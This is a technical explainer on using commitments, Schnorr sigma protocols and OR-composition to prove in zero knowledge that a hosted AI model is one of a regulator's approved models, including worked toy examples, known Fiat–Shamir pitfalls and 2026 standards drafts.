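# Proving in zero knowledge that a deployed AI model is on an approved registry

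## What would a proof of registry membership have to show?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers have studied such proofs since the 1980s. In the past decade researchers have begun to apply them to machine learning, where the owner of a model usually wants to keep it secret and the people who depend on it want some assurance about it. For example, a regulator might ask a company to show that it runs a model from an approved list, and the company would want to do so without disclosing the model or its place on the list. In 1994 Ronald Cramer, Ivan Damgård and Berry Schoenmakers published a general method, called OR-composition, for proving that at least one of several statements is true without showing which. The method looks well suited to this task, but whether it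 suffices depends on what the proof has to establish.

Suppose a hospital pays for access to a hosted AI model. Its doctors send questions about drug interactions to the provider's servers, which return text. A regulator has examined the models on the market and approved forty for clinical use. The provider says its model is one of the forty, but it will not hand the model over, because it was expensive to train and a competitor could copy it. The provider also will not say which of the forty it is, because rivals could use the name to identify its supplier and attackers could use it to choose which known weaknesses to try.

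Five parties have a stake in the proof. The developer trained the model, and the deployer runs it and sells its answers to the user, here the hospital. The developer and deployer are often the same company, though a deployer may also license somebody else's model. The registrar approves models and publishes the list of them, the registry. An auditor tests models before approval, or checks afterwards that the deployer keeps to the terms.

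The hospital mainly distrusts the deployer, with reason. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) points out that users who reach a model only through an API (the interface through which programs send it requests) cannot tell which version is answering. They may be getting one that is cheaper to run than the one they pay for, and the drop in quality can be hard to notice. The deployer does not trust the hospital, or anyone else, with the model itself. Auditors are usually partly trusted. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) assumes an auditor who follows the agreed procedure but will learn whatever it can from it. Everyone has to rely on the registrar, because no cryptography can show that a model deserved its approval.

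### Weights, digests and commitments

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what it computes. A large language model has billions of them, and the file can be hundreds of gigabytes, so a registry can more easily work with a digest, a short string that a hash function computes from the file. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits whatever the size of the file. If any weight changes, the digest changes, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second file with the same digest. A deployer that rounds the weights so that the model fits on cheaper hardware therefore gets a new digest, even if the answers hardly differ.

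A digest alone does not keep the model's identity secret. The same file always gives the same digest, so anyone with a copy of a model can hash it and look for the result in the registry. Some of the forty registered models may be free to download. If the deployer published its model's digest, the hospital could identify the model by matching that digest to the digest of a known model.

A commitment avoids this by mixing in randomness. Luck and colleagues write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is a fresh random value. To open a commitment is to reveal m and ρ. Commitments are hiding, which means that the commitment itself reveals nothing about m, and binding, which means that nobody can feasibly open the same commitment to two different messages.

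In the hospital's case, the message is a digest. The registrar publishes forty commitments, one for each approved model. The deployer uses fresh randomness to commit to the digest of the model it says is in service, and publishes the result as the deployment commitment. Even if entry 17 holds the same digest, the two commitments look unrelated because their random values differ. Once the deployment commitment is public, binding prevents the deployer from later claiming that it was a commitment to a different model's digest.

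### Prover, verifier and witness

The deployer still has to show that its commitment holds the same digest as one of the forty. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the witness, which is the prover's secret that makes the statement true. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. A citizen (the prover) convinces the agency (the verifier) that they qualify without revealing their income (the witness).

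For the registry, the deployer is the prover and the hospital, or an auditor acting for it, is the verifier. Both can see the registry commitments C₁ to C₄₀ and the deployment commitment D. The witness is an entry number i, a digest m and two random values r and s, and the proof has to establish that

Cᵢ = Commit(m; r) and D = Commit(m; s), for some i from 1 to 40.

This formula is the standard definition of a commitment applied to the hospital's case, not taken from a published scheme for AI models. A proof that the formula holds is a membership proof. To be useful, it needs the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof.

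Completeness means that an honest prover convinces an honest verifier of a true statement. If the deployer did commit to the digest in entry 17 and follows the procedure, the hospital accepts.

Soundness means that a cheating prover, whatever it tries, has only a vanishingly small chance of convincing an honest verifier of a false statement. A deployer that committed to the digest of an unapproved model should therefore fail, however it departs from the procedure. For a registry, though, this version of soundness can be too weak. Balan and colleagues illustrate the problem with SHA-256, which maps 257-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs. Some two inputs must share an output, so anyone can prove that such a pair exists without knowing one. The same problem can arise with commitments. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, uses Pedersen commitments, which hide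 their contents perfectly because, for any message, some random value would have produced the same commitment. With such commitments, values exist that open any D to an approved digest, so a proof that they exist would be worthless. The deployer has to prove that it knows such values. Cryptographers call this stronger property knowledge soundness, and Luck and colleagues list it among the requirements for proofs about models.

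Zero knowledge means that the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The formal test is whether someone without the witness could produce a record of the exchange that looks like a real one; if so, the record cannot contain the secret. Suppose the hospital thought beforehand that each of the forty entries was equally likely. After checking the proof it should still give each of them one chance in forty. (The style of the answers may give the model away, but that leak is outside the proof.)

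### Membership, use and behaviour

A membership proof shows the hospital that the deployment commitment matches an approved entry. The hospital probably also wants to know that the committed weights produced the answer on the doctor's screen (use) and that the model acts as the registrar assumed when approving it (behaviour). These claims are easy to confuse because "we run an approved model" could mean any of them.

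A proof of registry membership covers only the value that the deployer has committed to, not the model that its servers run. A malicious deployer could therefore keep committing to the audited model while running a different one in production. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) call this the deployment integrity gap in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. Luck and colleagues call it model switching, and give the example of an insurer that passes an audit and might then decide claims with an unverified model.

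A membership proof does not show that the deployer possesses the approved weights. The witness is only a digest and a few numbers, so a developer could send it to a reseller that has never held the model, and the reseller's proof would pass.

Researchers treat the gap between registering a model and using it as an open practical problem. *zkComposer* (2026) starts from the difficulty of ensuring that companies hosting a certified model actually use it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) states that clients of cloud services have no guarantee that the intended model produced their responses. To establish use, a deployer also needs evidence such as a proof of inference (a cryptographic proof that committed weights produced a given output from a given input) or remote attestation (a statement, signed by hardware,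 about which code and data the hardware loaded).

The right weights can also produce a bad answer, so proving use does not prove good behaviour. Sometimes the approval is at fault. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who sees the audit data in advance can produce a model that passes on those data but performs badly on fresh data from the same distribution. Their attack works even if cryptography guarantees that the deployed model is the audited one. In other cases the problem is outside the weights. The deployer may put its own instructions in front of every question, or feed the model documents from a poor database, and a digest of the weights covers neither. A children's hospital may also buy a model that the registrar tested only on questions about adults.

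A provider can prove that a committed model produced an answer even if that model is on no registry, and an unapproved model may behave well. To link membership to use, both proofs must refer to the same deployment commitment. If the deployer proves membership for one commitment and inference for another, the hospital has two valid proofs but no evidence that an approved model answered its question.

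### What published work has proposed

ZKMLOps, an auditing framework by Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, is probably the closest published work to the hospital's problem. (MLOps is the engineering practice of deploying and maintaining machine-learning models.) In their example, a financial institution must prove to an auditing company that its credit risk scores come from "the declared, approved model" while keeping the model's parameters confidential.

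An architect and an engineer at the institution first record the audit's purpose, the stage of the model's life it covers and the chosen proof system, with a justification for each property that system lacks. The software then runs setup, key exchange, proof and verification. During setup it computes H(M), a hash over a bundle that includes the compiled model and its weights. Every later proof takes H(M) as a public input, so a proof made for one model cannot be used for another, and recompiling or recalibrating the model invalidates all earlier proofs. A second public value fixes the set of approved inputs. If the proof verifies, the auditor has evidence that the committed model produced a particular score from an approved input. The auditor weighs this evidence with the rest of the regulatory checklist, including separate evidence about what the production service runs, before issuing a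 certificate.

So ZKMLOps mostly concerns whether the declared model was used, and it covers only the answers that somebody audits, one inference at a time. Membership in a set barely arises, because there is one declared model and the auditor sees its H(M). An auditor who saw the same H(M) at two banks would know that both had committed to the same model. Scaramuzza and colleagues state that this kind of auditing still requires trust, but in the soundness of the cryptography and the binding between the model and H(M) instead of in the bank's honesty. The largest model they tested had 3.5 million parameters, far fewer than a language model with billions, and took about 7.8 seconds to prove.

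Earlier work had already proposed that a regulator certify a hidden model. In *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020), a regulator signs the hash of a model only if the model passes a fairness test. A client later receives the hash with each prediction and can check the signature. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) has the regulator sign a commitment instead of a hash, and calls what the user receives a "certified prediction".

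*ERC-7992* (Aryaethn, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes an actual registry. It gives each model a public number, stores hashes of its weights and architecture, and specifies how to check proofs of inference against them. It does not require anyone to approve a model before registration, so an entry is not evidence of a model's quality. All three designs can keep the weights secret, but none hides which model is answering, because every client of a given model receives the same hash, commitment or number.

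Surveys of verifiable machine learning do not list proof of registry membership as a separate topic. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 27 representative studies from June 2017 to August 2025 and sorts the field into verifiable training, verifiable testing (whether a reported accuracy comes from the declared test data) and verifiable inference. Membership in an approved set fits none of these categories. The earlier survey by Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri found that most research deals with inference. Balan and colleagues divide the life of a model into six stages, from raw data to the removal of training examples, and argue that what is missing is an efficient way to link proofs across stages. The hospital needs such a link between a model's membership in the registry and its use.

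OR-composition is also used in related work. Gopalakrishna's system lets one AI agent prove to another, for example, that a client's order is within a limit without disclosing the amount. One of its two proof engines splits the committed amount into bits and uses the 1994 construction to show that each bit is either 0 or 1. These proofs are about data that agents hold, and Gopalakrishna explicitly leaves proofs of a model's own computation out of scope. The system still has a gap similar to the one between membership and use, because a proof that the committed amount is within the limit cannot show that it is the amount in the client's records.

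There are closer parallels outside AI. *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Set Membership in Blockchain-Based Sensor Networks* (2024) builds its membership proofs on OR-composition. *Ballot stuffing and participation privacy in pollsite voting* (2022) contains a statement almost identical to the hospital's: given commitments C₁ to Cₙ and a value v, the prover knows a random value that opens one of them to v. Its protocol uses a different method, which is more efficient when the prover needs many such proofs against the same list. The value v is public in the voting case, but the registry digest has to stay secret because anyone with a copy of the model could recognise it, so the deployer needs its own commitment to compare with the list. No published scheme applies OR-composition to a registry of AI models, so anyone who wants one has to assemble it from parts designed for other purposes.

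## How does OR-composition of sigma protocols work?

*Proofs of Partial Knowledge and Simplified Design of Witness Hiding Protocols* (Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers, 1994) builds OR-composition out of sigma protocols, which are three-message proofs that the prover knows a secret. The prover sends a first message, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover responds. The paper's example is a sigma protocol by Claus Schnorr, which is also the easiest to follow.

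### Schnorr's protocol

The protocol uses a group, which is a set whose elements can be multiplied and divided. The number of elements, q, is prime. Every element is a power of one fixed element g, and exponents wrap around at q because g^q = 1. The prover has a secret number w, the witness, and publishes x = g^w. Finding w from x is the discrete logarithm problem. Nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to solve it in the groups cryptographers use, where q typically has about 256 bits.

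A small example group uses multiplication modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of g = 2 cycle through 11 values, so q = 11. If w = 7, then x = 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23.

To prove that it knows w, the prover goes through three messages with the verifier:

1. The prover picks a random number u below q and sends a = g^u.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge c below q and sends it.
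3. The prover sends the response t = u + cw, modulo q.

The verifier accepts if g^t = a · x^c. An honest prover always passes, because g^(u + cw) = g^u · (g^w)^c. In the toy group, u = 5 gives a = 9. The challenge c = 3 gives t = 5 + 21 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11. The verifier computes 2^4 = 16, and 9 · 13³ also equals 16 in this group.

The check convinces the verifier because of a property called special soundness. Suppose that a prover could answer two different challenges, c and c′, after the same first message a. Its responses t and t′ satisfy g^t = a · x^c and g^t′ = a · x^c′. Dividing one equation by the other removes a and leaves g^(t − t′) = x^(c − c′), so

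w = (t − t′) / (c − c′), modulo q.

Anyone who can answer two challenges can therefore calculate the secret. In the toy example, the challenge 8 would have produced the response 6, and (4 − 6)/(3 − 8) = 2/5, which is 7 modulo 11 because 5 · 7 = 35 leaves 2. A prover that does not know w can be ready for at most one of the q possible challenges, so it succeeds with probability of about 1/q. (The same calculation is a danger to honest provers: one that uses the same u twice gives its secret away.)

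The protocol also has a simulator, a procedure that fakes a transcript without the witness. It first picks the challenge c and the response t at random, then solves the verifier's equation for the first message, a = g^t · x^(−c). With c = 3 and t = 2 in the toy group, this gives a = 8, and the check passes because 2² = 4 and 8 · 13³ also reduces to 4 in the group. The calculation does not use the witness, w = 7. Schoenmakers (2026) shows in *Lecture Notes Cryptographic Protocols* that real and simulated transcripts have exactly the same distribution, because every triple (a, c, t) that passes the check occurs with probability 1/q² in both. Schnorr's protocol is therefore zero-knowledge when the verifier is honest.

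Simulation does not help a cheating prover in a live run, because it requires fixing the challenge before computing the first message, and in a live run the verifier sends the challenge after receiving that message. OR-composition depends on this difference in timing.

### From one statement to one of n

Suppose now that there are n public values, x₁ to xₙ, and the prover knows the discrete logarithm of only one of them, xⱼ. The prover must prove that it knows one of the logarithms without revealing j. If the two parties ran Schnorr's protocol n times side by side, the prover would fail in n − 1 of the runs. The protocol of Cramer and colleagues lets the prover fake those runs, but adds a constraint that prevents it from faking all n.

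1. For every branch i other than j, the prover picks cᵢ and tᵢ at random and simulates a first message, aᵢ = g^(tᵢ) · xᵢ^(−cᵢ). For branch j it picks a random u and computes aⱼ = g^u as usual. It sends all n first messages.
2. The verifier sends a single random challenge c.
3. The prover sets cⱼ to whatever makes the branch challenges add up to c, modulo q. It computes the honest response tⱼ = u + cⱼwⱼ and sends all n branch challenges and all n responses.

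The verifier checks that c₁ + … + cₙ = c and that each branch passes Schnorr's test.

An example in the toy group has three branches, with public values 3, 13 and 6. The prover knows only that 13 = 2^7. It simulates branches 1 and 3 using the challenges 4 and 9, runs branch 2 honestly with u = 5, and sends the first messages 12, 9 and 3. The verifier replies with c = 5, so the challenge for branch 2 must be 5 − 4 − 9 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11.

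| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public value xᵢ | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| How the prover made the branch | simulated | honest | simulated |
| First message aᵢ | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Branch challenge cᵢ | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Response tᵢ | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Both sides of the verifier's equation | 6 | 16 | 2 |

A simulated branch works only with the challenge the prover chose for it in advance. When the verifier sends c, n − 1 of the branch challenges are therefore already fixed, and the last one is determined because the challenges must sum to c. The prover cannot control that value, so it needs a real witness for that branch. A prover with no witness would have to simulate every branch, which would fix the sum before the verifier sent c, so it would pass only if c happened to equal that sum.

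The verifier sees three branches that all pass and three challenges with the right sum, but cannot tell that 3 was the forced challenge. A prover with a different witness could have produced the same table. In branch 1, the discrete logarithm of 3 is 8. Someone who knew this could have run that branch honestly with u = 10, which gives the first message 2^10 = 12, and simulated the other two branches with the challenges 3 and 9. The sum would then have forced c₁ = 4, and the response would have been 10 + 4 · 8 = 42, which is 9 modulo 11. Someone who knew the discrete logarithm of 6 could have done the same with branch 3.

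### Why the proof is sound and the branch stays hidden

Soundness follows from special soundness in a single branch. Suppose a prover, using any strategy, can answer a noticeable share of the possible challenges after sending some set of first messages. Then one can run it, rewind it to just after those messages, and run it again until it has answered two different challenges, c and c′. (Rewinding happens only in the security proof, not in the protocol.) The branch challenges add up to c in one run and c′ in the other, so they must differ in at least one branch i. That branch now has two accepted responses to different challenges after the same first message, so the formula above yields wᵢ. A prover that succeeds more often than by luck therefore knows a witness for at least one statement, which is the knowledge soundness the hospital needs.

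The other half of the argument is to show witness indistinguishability, which means that the verifier cannot tell which of several possible witnesses the prover used. Everything the verifier sees must have the same distribution whichever j the prover started from. For Schnorr branches, one can check this message by message.

Each first message is a uniformly random group element. In the honest branch this holds because u is random. In a simulated branch it holds because tᵢ is random, which also makes the first message independent of cᵢ. The first messages therefore carry no information about j, so even a dishonest verifier that computes c from them cannot make c depend on j. The prover draws n − 1 of the branch challenges at random and calculates the remaining one so that they add up to c. The result is a uniformly random list of n numbers with sum c, whichever one was calculated. Finally,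 for a given aᵢ and cᵢ exactly one response passes the check, so the responses add no information about j.

This argument does not assume that the verifier follows the protocol or has limited computing power. Cramer and colleagues write that the prover reveals "no Shannon information" about which witnesses it knows. Even a verifier that could compute discrete logarithms could not find j from the transcript.

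### The general theorem

Theorem 8 of the 1994 paper goes beyond the one-of-n case to cover any rule about which sets of witnesses suffice, as long as adding witnesses to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. The paper's motivating example is an organisation such as a company, where certain groups of employees may sign on its behalf. A group should be able to show that it is entitled to sign without revealing who is in it. The paper calls the list of sufficient sets an access structure, Γ, and the sets on it qualified.

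To enforce such a rule, they replaced the sum of challenges with a secret sharing scheme, which splits a secret into n shares so that qualified sets of shares determine the secret and all other sets reveal nothing about it. The verifier's challenge becomes the secret, and the branch challenges become the shares.

The scheme uses Γ*, the dual of Γ, rather than Γ itself. A set belongs to Γ* exactly when the statements outside the set are not qualified in Γ. Suppose the prover has witnesses for a set A that is qualified in Γ and simulates the remaining statements. By the definition of the dual, those remaining statements are not qualified in Γ*. The shares the prover fixed for them in advance therefore do not constrain the secret, so the prover can complete them to a full set of shares for any challenge the verifier sends.

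The theorem needs two ingredients. One is a three-message proof of knowledge in which the verifier sends only random bits, with special soundness and a simulator that works for honest verifiers. (The paper also assumes that an honest prover always succeeds and that the number of possible challenges grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the statement.) The other is a "smooth" secret sharing scheme for Γ*. Smooth means that

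- shares are reasonably short, and sharing and reconstruction are efficient;
- anyone can test whether a full set of shares is consistent with a given secret;
- anyone can efficiently complete an unqualified set of shares to a full set for any secret;
- the shares in an unqualified set are independent and uniformly random.

Given both, there is a three-message, witness-indistinguishable proof that the prover knows witnesses for some set qualified in Γ. The proof relies on no unproven assumption about which problems are hard, and it needs roughly n times as much communication as a proof of one statement. The branches can be of different kinds. For example, one could prove knowledge of either a discrete logarithm or an RSA root (the secret in another common type of cryptography).

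The soundness argument carries over almost unchanged. Two different challenges are two different secrets, so at least one share must differ in every set qualified in Γ*. Each differing share yields a witness. The extracted witnesses therefore include at least one from every qualified set of Γ*, and any set with that property is qualified in Γ.

For the rule "at least d of n", the unqualified sets of Γ are those with fewer than d members. A set is therefore in Γ* when fewer than d statements lie outside it, that is, when it has at least n − d + 1 members. So Cramer and colleagues use a sharing scheme with threshold n − d + 1. In Shamir's scheme, the dealer picks a polynomial f of degree n − d whose value at 0 is the secret, and share i is f(i). The prover fixes n − d branch challenges by simulation, and the verifier's challenge supplies one more point. Together, these n − d + 1 points determine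 the polynomial and therefore the remaining d challenges.

Suppose n = 3 and d = 2, so f is a straight line. If the prover simulated branch 3 with challenge 9 and the verifier sends 5, the line through (0, 5) and (3, 9) modulo 11 is f(i) = 5 + 5i. Branches 1 and 2 must then use challenges 10 and 4, and the prover needs a witness for each. Two different polynomials of degree n − d agree in at most n − d places, so rewinding the prover and sending a different challenge changes the challenges in at least d branches, and each of those branches yields a witness.

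With d = 1 the threshold is n, so all n shares are needed to determine the secret. The simplest such scheme makes the secret the sum of n random numbers. The hospital needs only this case, because it is asking whether the deployer's model matches at least one entry.

For more complicated rules, a smooth scheme may not exist. The paper left open whether one always exists when n grows with the security parameter. Its Theorem 9 drops the condition that unqualified shares be uniformly random, if the simulator can produce a transcript for any given challenge, as Schnorr's can. This extends the method to any rule that a reasonably short formula of ANDs and ORs can express. The resources the proof needs then grow with the number of times a statement appears in the formula.

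### What a dishonest verifier could learn

Witness indistinguishability is weaker than zero knowledge. The simulator for Schnorr's protocol has to guess the challenge before it produces the first message. An honest verifier picks its challenge at random, so the simulator can pick it instead. A dishonest verifier might compute the challenge from the first message, for example by hashing it. The simulator's guess would then be right about once in q attempts, which is too rarely to be practical with a 256-bit q. With one-bit challenges, the simulator would need only two attempts on average, but a cheating prover would pass half the time, so the parties would have to repeat the protocol many times in sequence.

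This is a gap in existing proofs, and Schoenmakers notes that no attack on Schnorr's protocol is known. Some other sigma protocols fail against a dishonest verifier. Schoenmakers gives a variant in which the prover responds with t = cu + w instead of u + cw. This variant has special soundness and reveals nothing to an honest verifier, but a dishonest verifier can send c = 0 and receive the prover's secret, w.

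The OR-composition of Schnorr's protocol has the same gap. Schoenmakers proves that it is a sigma protocol and therefore zero-knowledge against honest verifiers. Theorem 8 guarantees only that dishonest verifiers cannot tell which witness the prover used. This guarantee is trivial if there is only one possible witness, as in Schnorr's protocol for a single x. A proof could also satisfy the definition while leaking something that all the witnesses have in common.

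Cramer and colleagues therefore also prove witness hiding, which means that talking to the prover does not help even a dishonest verifier compute a witness. This property holds when there are at least two minimal qualified sets, as in every one-of-n proof with n ≥ 2, and the n statements were generated independently by a procedure whose outputs nobody can feasibly solve.

A verifier that could extract a witness from the conversation could also be used to solve a discrete logarithm problem. Someone could place an unsolved problem at a random position among n − 1 problems they had solved themselves, then play the prover using one of their own witnesses. Because of witness indistinguishability, the verifier can't tell which problem was unsolved, so on average at least one in n of its successes would solve that problem. This contradicts the assumption that such problems are hard, so no such verifier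 exists. For one-of-two proofs, the result holds even without this assumption.

OR-composition can repair a protocol that is unsafe on its own. In a one-of-two version of the variant that leaks w, the dishonest verifier can choose only the sum of the challenges. The prover picks the simulated branch's challenge at random, which makes the honest branch's challenge random too, so the verifier cannot set it to 0. However, the theorem on witness hiding requires the branches to be independent. In a registry proof every branch would involve the same deployment commitment, so the theorem would not apply directly.

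More recent guides advise against running sigma protocols interactively. *A Spec for Σ-Protocols* (Orrù and Krenn, 2023), a draft for a community standard, states that implementers must not do so. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a March 2026 working draft for the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), calls the protocols insecure against malicious verifiers. Schoenmakers is less strict and allows Schnorr's protocol for identification. The stricter advice makes sense for a specification that has to cover many protocols and many careless users, and implementers can follow it with little extra work.

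### Replacing the verifier with a hash

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's challenge c with the output of a hash function. The prover computes its first messages, hashes them together with the statement to get c, then responds as before and publishes everything as a single message. If the hash behaves like a random function, the prover cannot predict c before settling on its first messages, just as with an honest verifier. Because the verifier no longer chooses the challenge, a dishonest one cannot influence the proof. The March draft describes the resulting proofs as statistically zero-knowledge, meaning that even someone with unlimited computing power would learn almost nothing from them.

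For a one-of-n proof, the prover needs to publish only the n branch challenges and the n responses. The verifier computes each first message as aᵢ = g^(tᵢ) · xᵢ^(−cᵢ), hashes these messages with the statement, and checks that the hash equals the sum of the branch challenges. With 256-bit numbers, the proof takes 64 bytes per branch, or 2,560 bytes for forty branches.

This proof differs from the live protocol in three ways. First, anyone can check it, so the recipient can pass it on as evidence. A transcript of a live run convinces nobody else, because the recipient could have simulated it. Second, a cheating prover can privately try as many first messages as it likes, so q has to be large enough to defeat billions of attempts. Third, an old proof remains valid unless something ties it to a particular occasion. Orrù and Krenn suggest hashing a context label that can contain a session identifier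 or a timestamp.

The hash also has to cover the whole statement. Schoenmakers sets the reader an exercise that shows what happens otherwise. Take a Pedersen commitment B = g^m · h^s, where m is the hidden message, s is random, and h is another group element whose discrete logarithm nobody knows. To prove that m is 0 or 1, one uses OR-composition to show that either B or B/g is a power of h. Suppose that the hash covers only the two first messages. A forger can then proceed as follows:

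1. Pick random numbers k, u₀ and u₁ and set a₀ = g^k · h^(u₀) and a₁ = h^(u₁).
2. Compute c by hashing a₀ and a₁, and use the branch challenges c₀ = c and c₁ = 0.
3. Only now choose the commitment: B = g^(−k/c) · h^s, for any s.
4. Respond with t₀ = u₀ + cs and t₁ = u₁.

The branch for 0 passes because the factor g^k in the first message cancels the power of g in B^c. The branch for 1 passes because its challenge is 0, which removes B from the equation. But B commits to −k/c, which is almost never 0 or 1. If the hash had included B, the forger would have had to fix B before learning c, and the attack would fail. A deployer would be well placed to mount this kind of attack because it chooses its own deployment commitment.

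*Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), the companion IRTF draft of November 2026, calls it "notoriously easy" to get the transform wrong. It has the prover feed a 32-byte session identifier and the full statement, including every group element separately, into the hash before any of the prover's messages. *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), the draft on the sigma protocols, gives the example of a statement that involves the sum of two public elements. If the prover hashes only the sum, the same proof is valid for any other pair with that sum.

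Even for a correct transform, the security proof idealises the hash as a truly random function. Schoenmakers constructs a sigma protocol that reveals the prover's secret if the prover uses one particular hash function that is built into the protocol. The example is contrived, and cryptographers generally accept the idealisation in practice.

### Later variants

The forger in the exercise succeeds by choosing the statement late. *Online/Offline OR Composition of Sigma Protocols* (Ciampi, Persiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that interactive protocols have the same weakness. In Schnorr's protocol, the prover can compute a = g^u without x, so a designer might let it name x in the third message. A cheating prover could then wait for the challenge and construct an x that fits.

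The 1994 method requires all n statements to be fixed before the proof begins, because the simulator needs every xᵢ to produce the first messages. This is safe, but it can add rounds when the proof is part of a larger protocol, and the prover cannot do any of the work before it knows the statements.

Ciampi and colleagues built a version in which none of the n statements need to be fixed until the third message. The prover computes n honest first messages and sends commitments to them. Some of these commitments are binding, and the others have a trapdoor that lets the prover open them to a different value later. The verifier cannot tell the two kinds apart, but the prover has to show that enough commitments are binding. Once the statements are known, the prover responds honestly in the binding positions and opens the other commitments to simulated first messages. To stay sound when a cheating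 prover chooses the statements, the construction needs a strengthened sigma protocol in each branch. It also assumes that nobody can tell g^(vw) from a random element when given g^v and g^w, whereas the 1994 method needs no computational assumption. Being able to fix the statements late is of little use when a registry publishes its entries in advance.

In *Non-Interactive Composition of Sigma-Protocols via Share-then-Hash* (2020), Abe, Ambrona and colleagues proposed a smaller change, hashing each share before using it as a branch challenge. One reason is that some sigma protocols have a weaker form of special soundness, in which it takes three answers to reveal the witness. Abe and colleagues show that it is essential to the 1994 construction that two answers be enough, a requirement Cramer and colleagues had called "not a serious restriction".

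In a protocol by Jacques Stern, the challenge is 0, 1 or 2, and a cheating prover can prepare for any two of the three values. Suppose an OR-proof combines two runs by requiring the branch challenges to add up to the verifier's challenge modulo 3. A cheating prover can prepare for 0 and 1 in one branch and for 1 and 2 in the other, which covers every sum: 1 + 2 gives 0, 0 + 1 gives 1, and 0 + 2 gives 2. The prover then passes every time without any witness, so repeating the protocol does not help. Hashing the shares prevents the attack, because the prover can no longer steer the branch challenges towards the prepared values.

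This matters for proofs that must withstand quantum computers. A large quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms and so forge Schnorr-based proofs. It still could not learn from old proofs which branch was the honest one, because that protection does not depend on any problem being hard to compute. The March IRTF draft therefore recommends other systems for soundness against quantum attackers, and it names Stern-type code-based protocols as an option. Using such a protocol in the 1994 construction without further changes would produce a proof that anyone could forge.

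Share-then-hash also needs fewer branch transcripts when a formula repeats statements. For (x₁ and x₂) or (x₁ and x₃) or (x₃ and x₄), the 1994 method needs six transcripts, while share-then-hash needs four, one for each distinct statement. A plain one-of-n proof has no repeated statements, so it doesn't benefit. Abe and colleagues also prove that, under suitable assumptions, their proofs are simulation-extractable, which means roughly that a cheating prover who has seen many simulated proofs still needs a witness. Orrù and Krenn note that ordinary OR-composition lacks this property.

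### Standards and software in 2026

Nobody has yet finished a standard for OR proofs. The 2023 draft by Orrù and Krenn specified OR-composition step by step. The current IRTF draft on sigma protocols, version 03 of August 2026, covers only proofs for systems of linear equations in a group, which include Schnorr's protocol and proofs about Pedersen commitments. It handles AND-composition directly. Orrù and Yun leave out OR and threshold composition, although they designed the draft's interface so that others can add them. An engineer who follows the draft would have a precise specification of each branch but would have to supply the OR-composition.

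In *SIGMA-RS* (2026), Orrù, Tulloch and colleagues published software libraries for that step, written in the programming language Rust, that implement AND, OR and threshold composition as described in the 1994 paper. They built the libraries for anonymous credentials, which let people prove that they are entitled to a service without identifying themselves, and tested them on systems from the Tor anonymity network and a project that measures internet censorship. On a laptop, creating or checking the proofs for one request took at most about 2.5 milliseconds on average in native code, and up to 11 milliseconds for a client in WebAssembly, a format for code that runs in web browsers. The tests did not cover one-of-forty proofs, but the timings suggest that this kind of arithmetic takes little compute.

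The libraries also deal with two leaks that do not appear in the mathematics, one of which is timing. Honest and simulated branches involve different calculations, so a straightforward program could reveal the honest branch by how long it takes. Orrù and colleagues run both procedures on every branch, then select the right result in the same amount of time whichever branch is honest. They checked this with statistical timing tests, which they describe as a useful litmus test but generally weaker than formal analysis.

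The other leak occurs when the same secret number appears in two branches, or both inside and outside the OR. A naive program might create one first message for that number and use it in both places. The two places receive different challenges, so the proof would contain two responses to one first message, and anyone could calculate the secret using the formula for special soundness. The compiler in SIGMA-RS detects such statements and rewrites them to give each branch its own copy of the secret, with a Pedersen commitment to ensure the copies are equal.

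## How would the proof be built for a registry of models?

The registrar needs commitments that work with a Schnorr-type proof. Pedersen commitments are the obvious candidates, because they use the same groups as Schnorr's protocol and because dividing one Pedersen commitment by another gives a new Pedersen commitment. The parts of the construction come from published work on payments, voting and signatures.

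### Committing to a digest

A Pedersen commitment needs a group with a prime number q of elements and two of those elements, g and h. To commit to the digest mᵢ of model i, one picks a random number rᵢ below q and computes

Cᵢ = g^(mᵢ) · h^(rᵢ).

One can read a SHA-256 digest as a number and reduce it modulo q. Groups used in practice have about 2^256 elements, so nobody could feasibly find two models with the same exponent.

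The commitment hides the digest completely, because the factor h^(rᵢ) makes Cᵢ equally likely to be any element of the group. Even someone with unlimited computing power and copies of all forty models could not match a model to an entry.

Binding is weaker, because it depends on nobody knowing the number x for which h = g^x. Suppose someone can open a commitment both to m, with randomness r, and to a different digest m′, with randomness r′. Then g^m · h^r = g^(m′) · h^(r′), and therefore

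x = (m − m′) / (r′ − r), modulo q.

Schoenmakers explains that anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can calculate the discrete logarithm x, a calculation that is infeasible in a well-chosen group. Conversely, anyone who knows x can open any commitment to any digest.

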